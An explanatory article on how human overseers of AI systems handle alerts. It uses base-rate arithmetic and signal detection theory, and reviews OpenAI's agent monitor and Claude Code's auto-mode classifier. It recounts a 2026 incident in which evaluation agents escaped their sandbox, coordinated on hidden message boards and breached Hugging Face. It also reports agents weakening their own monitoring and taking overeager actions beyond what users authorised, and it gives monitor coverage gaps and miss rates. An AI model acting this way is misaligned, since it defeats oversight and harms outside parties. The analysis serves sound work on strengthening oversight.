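# Alert prioritisation and continuous training for human overseers of AI systems

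## What AI overseers do and how alerts overload them

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person monitors what the system does and has the power to correct or stop it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires this for systems it classifies as high-risk. Oversight is difficult largely because AI systems produce more than people can read. Software therefore picks out items for human attention, but it often picks too many. Alert prioritisation means choosing which of those items a person sees, and in what order. Continuous training keeps that person able to judge them long after the first course ends, including through periods when almost nothing goes wrong.

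### The overseer's work

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that reduces the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It consists of monitoring the system and intervening when something is wrong. Here, "deliberate" means that an organisation has to name the people, train them and give them a place in its structure. An overseer is a person assigned to this work, also called a "reviewer" when the work is judging items one by one. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), overseers are typically experts in the relevant field or people trained to detect AI failures.

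A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly plans a step, carries it out with software tools and observes the result. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that the software around the model can include approval checkpoints, where the agent halts until the programmer answers. For example, the agent might halt before deleting a folder and show the command to the programmer, who may or may not read it before pressing a key.

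A compliance officer at a bank works at a slower pace. The bank's agents verify new clients' identities, pull their credit histories and look for compliance risks, and at the end of the day the officer reads the log entries that a program has flagged. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) use client onboarding as their example in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, and point out that somebody has to decide whether the agent's judgment was defensible or discriminatory. That decision takes knowledge of banking as well as skill at sorting alerts, and it comes too late for the client if the agent has already acted.

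Finally, a radiologist may check a model's recommendations. The software marks suspect regions on a head scan and gives a probability that the patient is bleeding, and the radiologist accepts or overrides the finding. Gaube and colleagues observe that such a person is both a user and an overseer of the system.

All these people respond to alerts. An alert is any signal that prompts a person to look at an item. The programmer's alerts are approval requests, which also halt the system until somebody answers. The escalation rate is the share of a system's items or actions that goes to a person. It is 100% for a radiologist who checks every scan and perhaps 1% for the bank. Triage is deciding which alerts a person sees, in what order and how soon. The stakes of triage are rising because agents increasingly act rather than only advise. Srikumar and Nguyen report that tools for editing files, running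 code or executing financial transactions made up 27% of the tools agents used in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026.

### Why an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, and 1 in 10,000 is bad because the agent, for example, leaks a password or wipes a customer's records. At this prevalence (the share of actions that are bad), there are ten bad actions a day. An automatic monitor checks every action. It flags 99% of bad actions (its hit rate) and 1% of good actions (its false-alarm rate).

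The monitor flags 9.9 of the ten bad actions on an average day. It also flags 1% of the 99,990 good ones, which is another 1,000. The overseer therefore receives about 1,010 alerts, of which about ten are real. The share of alerts that turn out to be real problems is the precision, and with prevalence p, hit rate H and false-alarm rate F it comes to

precision = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F] = 0.000099 / (0.000099 + 0.009999) ≈ 0.0098,

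or just under 1%. At three minutes per alert the pile takes about 50 hours to read, which would occupy more than six people for eight hours without a break. A single overseer on an eight-hour shift could give each alert 28 seconds. If the overseer kept to three minutes and took alerts at random, 160 of them would fit into the day, and they would contain one or two of the ten bad actions.

People tend to find the 1% surprising. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, obtained it from a medical test with the same figures, then applied the reasoning to software that detects break-ins on computer networks. He imagined a small installation with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering the detection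 rate to 70% would only reduce that share to about 58%. The false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate because it applies to an enormous number of harmless events. In the company's case, a perfect detection rate would leave precision at 1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to a hundredth of its current level would raise it to about a half.

One way to raise precision is to have a second monitor check what the first one flags. If the second monitor had the same 99% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate, and the two erred independently, it would cut the company's 1,010 alerts to about twenty, half of them real. But both models will often flag the same harmless action, so the real gain is likely to be smaller. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a similar system at the AI company Anthropic, which runs a light check on all traffic and a heavier analysis only on what that check flags.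 The aim there was to reduce computation, and the overhead fell from 23% to about 1%.

Low precision wastes reviewers' time and also causes alert fatigue, a declining response to alerts after many have proved unimportant. When the alerts are approval requests, this is called approval fatigue. Axelsson expected that a security officer whose alarms were mostly false would soon ignore all of them, even if there were few enough to investigate every one. If he was right, hiring more reviewers would get the alerts read but wouldn't make them more believable. He had no experiments from computer security, so he relied on research in power stations, paper mills and ships. From this he judged that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. He also repeated old burglars' advice to tamper with an alarm during normal working hours, when the guards are used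 to it going off.

Reid and colleagues list among the failures that concern them in systems of many agents "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene".

### Trusting the machine too much

An overseer can also err through automation bias, which means accepting an automated system's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, takes its formal definition of the bias from Mosier and colleagues. That definition distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system gave no warning.

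The experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* shows both. Correct computer support reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants took that to mean the prescription was safe, and they missed 28.7% more errors than people without the software. The monitor in the example above misses about one bad action every ten days, and an overseer who reads only alerts will never see those actions.

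Expertise only partly protects overseers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong rather than right, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The AI was simulated and gave wrong suggestions in 12 of 40 cases, so these figures do not apply directly to clinical practice.

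*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes people as least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are handling several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of a shift. The vigilance decrement, which psychologists have studied since the 1940s, may partly explain the end-of-shift effect: people detect less the longer they monitor. Detection can also suffer when bad items are rare, since people who seldom see one may become more reluctant to call anything bad.

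### Telling reluctance from lost skill

A reviewer who starts missing things may not have got worse at reviewing. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with decisions on uncertain evidence, explains why. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who check AI outputs for inaccuracy and unfairness.

The theory pictures each item as giving the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is bad. Bad items give more on average, but the amounts vary and the two groups overlap. The reviewer flags everything above a certain level of evidence. Performance then depends on how far apart the groups lie, which is the reviewer's sensitivity (d′), and on where the reviewer sets the bar, which is the criterion (c). Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

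d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H and F are now the reviewer's own hit and false-alarm rates. The function z(p) gives the point on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has a fraction p of the area under the curve to its left. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.10) is −1.28. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell bad items from good ones, and larger values mean the reviewer distinguishes them better. A c of 0 means the reviewer has no bias towards flagging or not flagging, and a positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to flag.

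A reviewer might begin the day with a hit rate (H) of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate (F) of 0.10. If the hit rate has dropped to 0.75 by late afternoon, the explanation depends on how the false-alarm rate has changed.

| Reviewer | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| Afternoon, more reluctant | 0.75 | 0.03 | 2.56 | 0.60 |
| Afternoon, less able | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.35 | 0.00 |

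If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.03, then d′ = 0.674 + 1.881, still about 2.56. This reviewer can tell good from bad as well as in the morning and has only become more reluctant to flag. If the false-alarm rate rose to 0.25, the reviewer has lost some of that ability. A supervisor who counts only catches will see the same drop in both cases.

The two reviewers need different remedies. A manager can ask the reluctant reviewer to flag more readily, or reduce the consequences of a mistaken flag for the person who raises it, and the figures should return to their morning levels. The same request would bring the less able reviewer's hit rate back to 0.90 but push the false-alarm rate to about 0.47, so nearly half of all good items would be flagged. That reviewer needs better evidence or a better ability to read it, which could come from a rest, more time per item, a clearer display or practice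 with feedback. Stanislaw and Todorov report that when factory inspectors catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, it is usually because their criterion has changed, and that remedies based on this finding would fail where sensitivity had declined.

The formulas separate the two causes cleanly only if the evidence from good and bad items follows bell curves of equal width. This can be checked with graded confidence ratings, but not with yes-or-no answers alone. The formulas also give no usable result when a reviewer catches five bad items out of five, because z is infinite for a hit rate of 1. A common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the counts of bad and good items, so five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6.

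Monitors have a criterion as well, and it is usually easier to move than a person's. The 99% and 1% monitor has a d′ of 4.65. If its owner raised the threshold until it caught only 90% of bad actions, the same formulas would put its false-alarm rate near 0.04%. The daily pile would shrink from 1,010 alerts to about 46, nine of them real, and the reading time from 50 hours to a little over two. The price is roughly one more bad action a day that no person sees. Whether that is a good bargain depends on what a bad action costs, and on whether anyone was really reading the 1,010. (The calculation also leans on the far tails of the bell curve, where real monitors may not oblige.)

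### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that fewer alerts and better software can make the overseer's job harder. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, with examples from the flight deck. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which is mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that watching does not exercise. Bainbridge noted that an experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it swing around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Operators also need knowledge of how the process behaves, which they develop only by acting and seeing the result, and recall easily only if they use it often. They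 have to take over when something is already wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

She cited wartime and post-war vigilance research for the claim that nobody can keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Alarms must therefore monitor the source, and somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not ensure attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The problem is deeper when a computer has the job because it makes better decisions than a person could. The operator can then judge only whether its decisions look acceptable, and has no firm basis for doing so.

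Her remedies mostly involved practice. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period each shift or, failing that, train on a simulator. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training should teach general strategies rather than fixed responses. She advised against making the computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

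She made one exception, for plants with frequent alarms, where operators get plenty of experience in their ordinary work. This may offer little reassurance about AI overseers, because nearly all of their practice would be in dismissing alerts. If six people shared the company's 1,010 daily alerts, each would see about 170 a day, of which fewer than two would be real.

*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on earlier studies, and reading an agent's log is not much like steadying a chemical process. Still, recent writers on AI have taken up the argument. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies it to people who delegate work to agents and adds that some users may never acquire the skills in the first place, such as an experienced developer who uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. Direct evidence is limited. One published study found a loss of skill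 among doctors after the introduction of software that helps them find polyps during colonoscopy, but *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* describes the evidence on the question as still scarce. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) similarly notes that little is known about how the quality of oversight changes over shorter periods, while a person keeps working with an agent and nothing signals a need for closer scrutiny.

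### Three questions for every case

The same three questions apply to all oversight arrangements, from OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents before the 2026 breach of Hugging Face to X-ray screening at an airport.

The alerts that reach a human overseer depend on the monitor's hit and false-alarm rates, how common real problems are, and the triage that reduces, say, a thousand alerts to a number someone can read.

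Bainbridge's argument implies that an overseer's preparation should be assessed over a whole working life, because skills may fade even after an excellent first course.

An overseer's performance is hard to judge without tests, because no alert records a real miss and the overseer's own impressions are a poor substitute. In a small pilot study, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a group made up mostly of nurses reported less trust in an AI's incorrect recommendations than in its correct ones, but still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

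## OpenAI's agent monitoring and the alerts before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI monitors its own coding agents at roughly the scale of the company imagined above, but has people review far fewer alerts. It described the monitor in March 2026. In July, during a test of hacking ability, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was not running the monitor on that test. Staff had still received several warnings by other routes, and had investigated at least two of them before the break-in.

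### The monitor OpenAI described in March

The monitor is a language model, GPT-5.4. It receives an agent's full conversation, including the agent's commands, their results, and its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). According to LLMBase's *openai coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment*, the monitor reviews each conversation within 30 minutes of completion, sorts worrying behaviour into categories and assigns a severity level. Staff from OpenAI's Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response teams then investigate possible problems, usually after the agent has finished. According to AINews' *openai uses gpt 5 4 to monitor ai agents revealing misalignment risks*, OpenAI's long-term aim is to check actions before agents carry them out.

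In about five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's steps through a task). About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity and went to people. None reached the highest level, which AINews says is reserved for rare, high-stakes cases such as coherent scheming, in which an AI consistently pursues hidden aims of its own.

People received an average of 6.6 moderate alerts a day over the five months. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, the monitor reviewed about 130,000 trajectories a day and sent one in 20,000 to a person at this level, compared with about one action in 100 at the imagined company. At an hour per alert, one person could review OpenAI's daily alerts in a working day. That is far below the volume that causes approval fatigue in people who use coding agents all day. However, the alerts could have arrived unevenly,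 with a quiet month followed by a day with sixty.

It is much harder to tell whether these were the right seven. Many of the 1,000 came from red-teaming, in which staff play the attacker. Those cases resemble seeded test items, which are known bad items placed in real work. They could give a hit rate, but only with both the number of attempts and the number caught. The precision on ordinary work is also missing. AINews puts each common type of misbehaviour at under 1% of traffic, but 1% of 20 million is 200,000, so a great deal of minor misconduct could fall below the level at which anybody reads it.

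OpenAI compared the monitor with its employees and found that it had flagged every interaction that staff independently reported, as well as others. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If the monitor flags all n of them, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is roughly 3/n, so 30 reports would still be compatible with a miss rate of about 10%. A larger problem is that the comparison leaves out cases that both the monitor and the staff missed, which may well differ from those that staff notice.

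OpenAI's monitoring also has gaps in coverage. OpenAI said in March that less than 0.1% of activity fell outside the monitoring, but this figure was for its coding agents. Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*, reports estimates from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring, compared with only about 75% to 94% of the agent traffic that reached strong models through an internal programming interface. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe a three-week outside test that found several vulnerabilities in the monitor as it stood up to 21 July. Rein works at METR and Kaufman at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards,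 but the outside testers have not verified this.

### Five dates before the disclosure

The July test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Its agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Most of what outsiders know about the warnings comes from a technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

An internal team saw the first signs in late May, during training. It observed an agent using an improvised message board, where agents in separate runs left notes for each other, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. OpenAI does not record what the team decided. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, reads the episode as a decision not to interfere and not to pass the information up. He may be right, though the team could also have told somebody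 who then did nothing. He complains that the report contains no reasoning from OpenAI's employees, which leaves the motives for every decision below open to guesswork. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, write that the company knew of the internet access in late May. At least one team did, but this turned out not to mean that the company as a whole knew.

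On 27 June a cybersecurity tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were communicating without authorisation on a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, counts this among the warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The agents had gained administrator access to an internal software server on 26 June, but OpenAI mentions responders finding this only on 5 July. Nobody has published the reason for the advice to let the run continue. The staff may have found an alert about hacking less alarming because it came from a hacking test.

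The server failed late on 4 July under the volume of the agents' activity. According to the main text of OpenAI's report, a monitoring alert followed on 5 July; according to its table of events, responders noticed unusual activity while restoring the service. They found the administrator-level compromise, took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route they had identified. Rebuilding the server wiped the message board as a side effect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the leaders responsible for this response did not know about the board or the significance of the agents' communication. The team in May had seen the board, and the responders in June had identified it eight days earlier.

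OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July but does not name the person who approved the restart. The repair had closed a hole in the server, but the leaders did not know that agents had been using it to work together, so they had little reason to ask whether the agents would look for another hole. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again, and they had a new message board that afternoon. They compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

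The alert that led to a full response came on 19 July, when the cybersecurity tool flagged unusual identity-related requests. Responders linked them to an ExploitGym run and, on 20 July, found evidence connecting the agents to Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped the evaluations, informed Hugging Face the same day and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. Executive leadership now received regular reports, though the intrusion into Hugging Face had already been over for six days.

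### Where each response failed

Oversight can fail at detection, when nothing signals the problem, or at triage, when a signal exists but nobody looks at it in time. It can also fail at judgement, when somebody looks but decides wrongly, or at escalation, when their findings do not reach the people who could act on them. The table uses these four kinds of failure to classify the published record.

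| Date | Detection | Triage | Judgement | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed, about two weeks after the first message on the board | No known alert to rank | Unknown | Failed: incident leaders did not know of the board in July |
| 27 June | A tool caught the network activity, but responders apparently missed the administrator access | Worked: responders investigated | Failed: the run continued | Failed: the finding did not inform the July response |
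| 5–7 July | Late: nine days after agents gained administrator access | Worked | Partly failed: a repair, then a restart | Leaders took part without the earlier findings |
| 8–18 July | Failed: OpenAI dates its detection to 19 July | Nothing to rank | No decision to make | Nothing to pass on |
| 19–20 July | Late: eight days after agents first entered Hugging Face's systems | Worked | Worked | Worked |

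Ranking the alert of 27 June higher would have changed little, because people opened it, investigated it and traced it to the right place. This makes it the strongest counterexample to the idea that better prioritisation will solve the problem. OpenAI's report and the press accounts of it do not give the number of alerts the on-call staff had that day, and they contain no evidence that volume affected the advice.

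OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, but it is easy to pick out the important alert once the outcome is known. To judge whether the on-call staff set their threshold unreasonably high, one would need to know how many similar alerts from hacking tests had proved harmless. The failure to pass on what people had found is harder to excuse, because telling the incident leaders about the message board would have taken very little effort, even if it had turned out not to matter.

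### Paging and pausing

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that OpenAI had announced faster alerts by 18 August. According to the technical report, OpenAI is extending chain-of-thought monitoring from coding agents to training and evaluations, and aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment.

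The teams then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the flag is a false positive. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on software that would stop an evaluation when nobody answers the page within a short time, and on tools to halt whole classes of evaluation at once.

On 27 June the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it, but under the new pause rule they would have to show that nothing was wrong before it could continue. In signal detection theory, this lowers the responders' criterion for stopping a run, so more harmless runs will stop. That seems worthwhile when the alternative is an intrusion into another company, although researchers who lose a week's work to a false alarm may press for exceptions.

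It is less certain whether the rule would have stopped the June run. The alert would have needed a severity high enough to page somebody, and responders would then have had to treat the message board as a genuine violation. If they had dismissed it as a false positive because it came from the hacking test, the run would have continued. It would help to define "false positive" so that responders know an alert with a known cause can still be a true alarm.

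OpenAI also plans to define which conduct triggers escalation, such as attempts to get past a boundary or unauthorised coordination between runs, and to apply the same procedure whether a monitor or an employee detects it. Such a procedure would have given the team in May somewhere to send its observation. OpenAI also says it will clarify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart, the last of which is directly relevant to the events of 7 July.

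### Would the newer monitor have caught it?

OpenAI claims in the technical report that its newer monitor would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI's own table of events allows a partial test of this claim. Agents reached the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and first obtained secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, over 76 hours later. A monitor that paged the team at any point in the first two days would therefore have given more than a day's warning.

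OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its new safeguards in place. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment for the test, and more than 30 hours before the breach. This fits the table if the escape was the one on 9 July. But by 08:30 UTC that day, 44 hours before the first disclosure from Hugging Face, agents were running code in an application that a customer had hosted on Modal, another cloud company. Unless "more than 30 hours" considerably understates the gap, the alert would have come too late for the Modal customer, though in time for Hugging Face.

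There are other reasons to treat the replay result with caution. While investigating, OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in the incident. If the deployed version has those improvements, the replay tested it on behaviour it had already been adjusted to catch. The result also leaves out false alarms, so a monitor that paged the security team about every hacking test would have passed while overwhelming the team with alerts. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, notes that the company carried out the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent validation.

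The events of 27 June suggest that even a timely page would not have been enough by itself. The claim that the monitor would have alerted staff is fairly plausible. Whether the alert would have prevented the breach depends on how staff would have responded, which a replay of the agents' activity cannot test.

A live case from September is better evidence, since nobody knew the answer beforehand. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. According to Business Today, the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training with rewards) for its most advanced models while it strengthened containment, according to Diario TI. This is a single case, and OpenAI could report it because the monitor caught it.

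### The monitor since October

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a monitor like the two-stage one in the earlier calculation, but with more automated stages before a person responds. The first stage uses activation probes, small classifiers that detect worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. A reviewing model then examines the agent's recent reasoning and tool use, and if it flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs the case. For sensitive work, another check compares the record with network logs before alerting a person.

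OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the traffic that the probes leave unflagged to the next layer, which makes it easier to estimate how much the probes miss. If the probes left a million items unflagged, the sample would contain 50,000, and finding ten bad items in it would suggest that the probes had missed about 200 in all. The estimate cannot include cases that the later layers also miss. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model, so the estimate does not cover these runs either, although they matter most.

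For that traffic, the reviewing model checks at the end of each turn, and OpenAI is moving towards checking at least every 30 minutes. Notification could then take up to 30 minutes and the decision to pause another 30, so an agent could keep running for about an hour and a half after a bad action even if everybody met the targets. The September response was much faster. In July, though, agents took 26 minutes to go from first obtaining Hugging Face's secrets to posting production credentials on their message board.

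According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools, had begun to require safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to proceed), and was holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. If that account is accurate, the wider monitoring closes much of the gap that left the July test unmonitored.

### Scoring the severity of agent failures

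Paging rules work only if a person or program assigns each alert the right severity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two cases in which agents weakened OpenAI's monitoring during ordinary engineering work. Neither case was rated P0, the highest severity and the only one that pages the security team immediately. Neither run stopped automatically.

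The criterion for assigning levels may matter as much as the number of levels. In March, OpenAI's example for its top level was coherent scheming, which concerns an agent's aims. But OpenAI describes the Hugging Face breach as a by-product of agents trying to solve their evaluation tasks. An organisation that reserved its highest level for hidden motives might rate such an intrusion too low. The newer escalation triggers are based on conduct, which responders can establish without first determining what an agent intended.

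*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts failure mode and effects analysis, a method from aerospace, car manufacturing and medical devices that lists the ways a system can fail and ranks them by risk. It rates each failure on severity (how bad the consequences are), probability (how likely it is to occur or recur) and exposure (how much of the system it affects, and for how long). Traditional versions use severity, occurrence and how easily the failure can be detected.

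To see what exposure adds, suppose each factor gets a score from 1 to 5 and the risk is their product. One agent leaving a note for another might score 2 for severity, 2 for probability and 1 for exposure, which makes 4. A month later, if the behaviour has recurred across many runs on a shared server, the scores might be 2, 5 and 5, which makes 50. A responder who looked only at the latest note would have no reason to react differently, so the method depends on somebody connecting it to the earlier reports. A well-known weakness of the method is that it can rank a catastrophic failure that seems very unlikely (5, 1 and 1) below a recurring nuisance (2, 3 and 3). It is safer to let a high enough severity score trigger a response whatever the product.

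Boston and colleagues use four levels, each with a prescribed response:

| Level | Consequence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| L1, catastrophic | The integrity of the whole process fails | Escalate at once and halt automated processing |
| L2, critical | Results are materially wrong or miss something significant | A person reviews before anyone relies on the results |
| L3, marginal | Results are worse but usable | Periodic sampling |
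| L4, negligible | Minimal effect on operations | Automatic handling or deferral |

OpenAI's pause rule comes closest to L1, but it gives people half an hour to rule out a false alarm before they stop the activity.

The researchers tried their scheme on an early-stage auditing system, using 220 runs over 120 sets of synthetic documents in which they had planted errors. Fixed rules sent 243 findings at L2 to people, about one per run, and 10,210 at L3 to automatic tracking, which cut the number of findings for human review by a factor of 43. Security operations centres also use models that learn to rank alerts from data.

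However, the monitors could not distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones, because faults in the connections between the system's parts masked the difference. The people who received the 243 findings would have learned about those faults, which were worth fixing, but even careful reading would not have led them to the planted errors.

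## Approval requests from coding agents

Unlike most of the alerts that OpenAI's staff investigate, an approval request comes before the agent acts, so a programmer who reads it can prevent damage by refusing. But a programmer may answer dozens or hundreds of requests a day in the middle of other work.

### How an agent asks permission

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the programmer types a request, such as "clean up old branches" (a branch is a separate line of work on the same code). The language model responds with a tool call, which is an instruction to the surrounding software, such as to run a command that deletes a branch. The software checks the call against a list of permission rules and runs the command if a rule allows it. Otherwise, the software pauses the agent and shows the programmer the command. The programmer can approve it, refuse it, or tell the software not to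 ask again about commands of that kind. The model then receives either the command's output or the refusal, and produces its next call.

In August 2026 Anthropic made a different arrangement, auto mode, the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A second language model, which acts as a classifier, now answers most of the requests that used to go to the programmer. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, every tool call falls into one of three tiers:

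- Tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading files or searching text, run freely. So do commands that the user has allowed through narrow rules.
- Edits inside the project folder also run without a check, because version control keeps a record of them that the programmer can review later.
- The classifier judges everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes outside the project folder.

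The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which might persuade the classifier that a deletion was safe, and the output of its tools, which might include hostile instructions from a web page. The first stage outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags a call, a second stage examines the same material and reasons step by step before deciding.

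When auto mode blocks an action, the agent normally receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way, and it continues without waiting for a person. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent told to clean up old branches listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete all that matched a pattern. Auto mode would block this because the deletion is irreversible and the programmer may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The programmer hears about blocked actions after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, or if the agent decides to ask.

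A request that reaches the programmer is therefore much more likely to deserve attention. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured, an agent would need to attempt about 5,000 harmless actions to receive twenty mistaken refusals, if the mistakes were spread evenly. However, the programmer has no chance to stop an action that the classifier wrongly allows.

### How often the classifier is wrong

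Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees' agents. The second contained 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to be helpful went beyond what the user had authorised. The third contained 1,000 artificial attempts to leak confidential data.

| | False alarms, ordinary actions | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, artificial data leaks |
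|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but the misses on overeager actions rise to two and a half times their earlier level. In the terms of signal detection theory, d′ goes from about 2.9 to 3.6 and c from roughly 0 to 0.85. So the full classifier is better at telling bad actions from good ones and also more reluctant to block. (These values combine hit rates from one set of actions with false-alarm rates from another, so they are only a rough guide.)

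The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the actions from sessions in which an employee had refused them or somebody had flagged them afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. It tended to treat a general request as permission for a specific act. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

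Whether 17% is acceptable depends on what the programmer would otherwise do. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reads every request carefully, so it matters how many people read them that way.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests according to the engineering post, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't show whether users read the requests. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refuses only dangerous requests will approve 99.9%. A user who approves 97% refuses 30 in every 1,000, but the dangerous one may not be among them. People also refuse commands for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when the agent is about to edit the wrong file.

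Other figures from Anthropic suggest that many users wanted the requests to stop. By June 2026, 62% had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Almost half of active command-line users had written a rule to let some shell commands through, and many of these rules, such as permission to run any Python program, were broad enough to cover nearly anything. This could still be reasonable in an isolated environment with nothing valuable in it.

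To test directly whether people pay attention to approval requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

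The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed. Both caught 137, and 110 got past both. Requiring approval from a tester as well as the classifier would have raised the share of these commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

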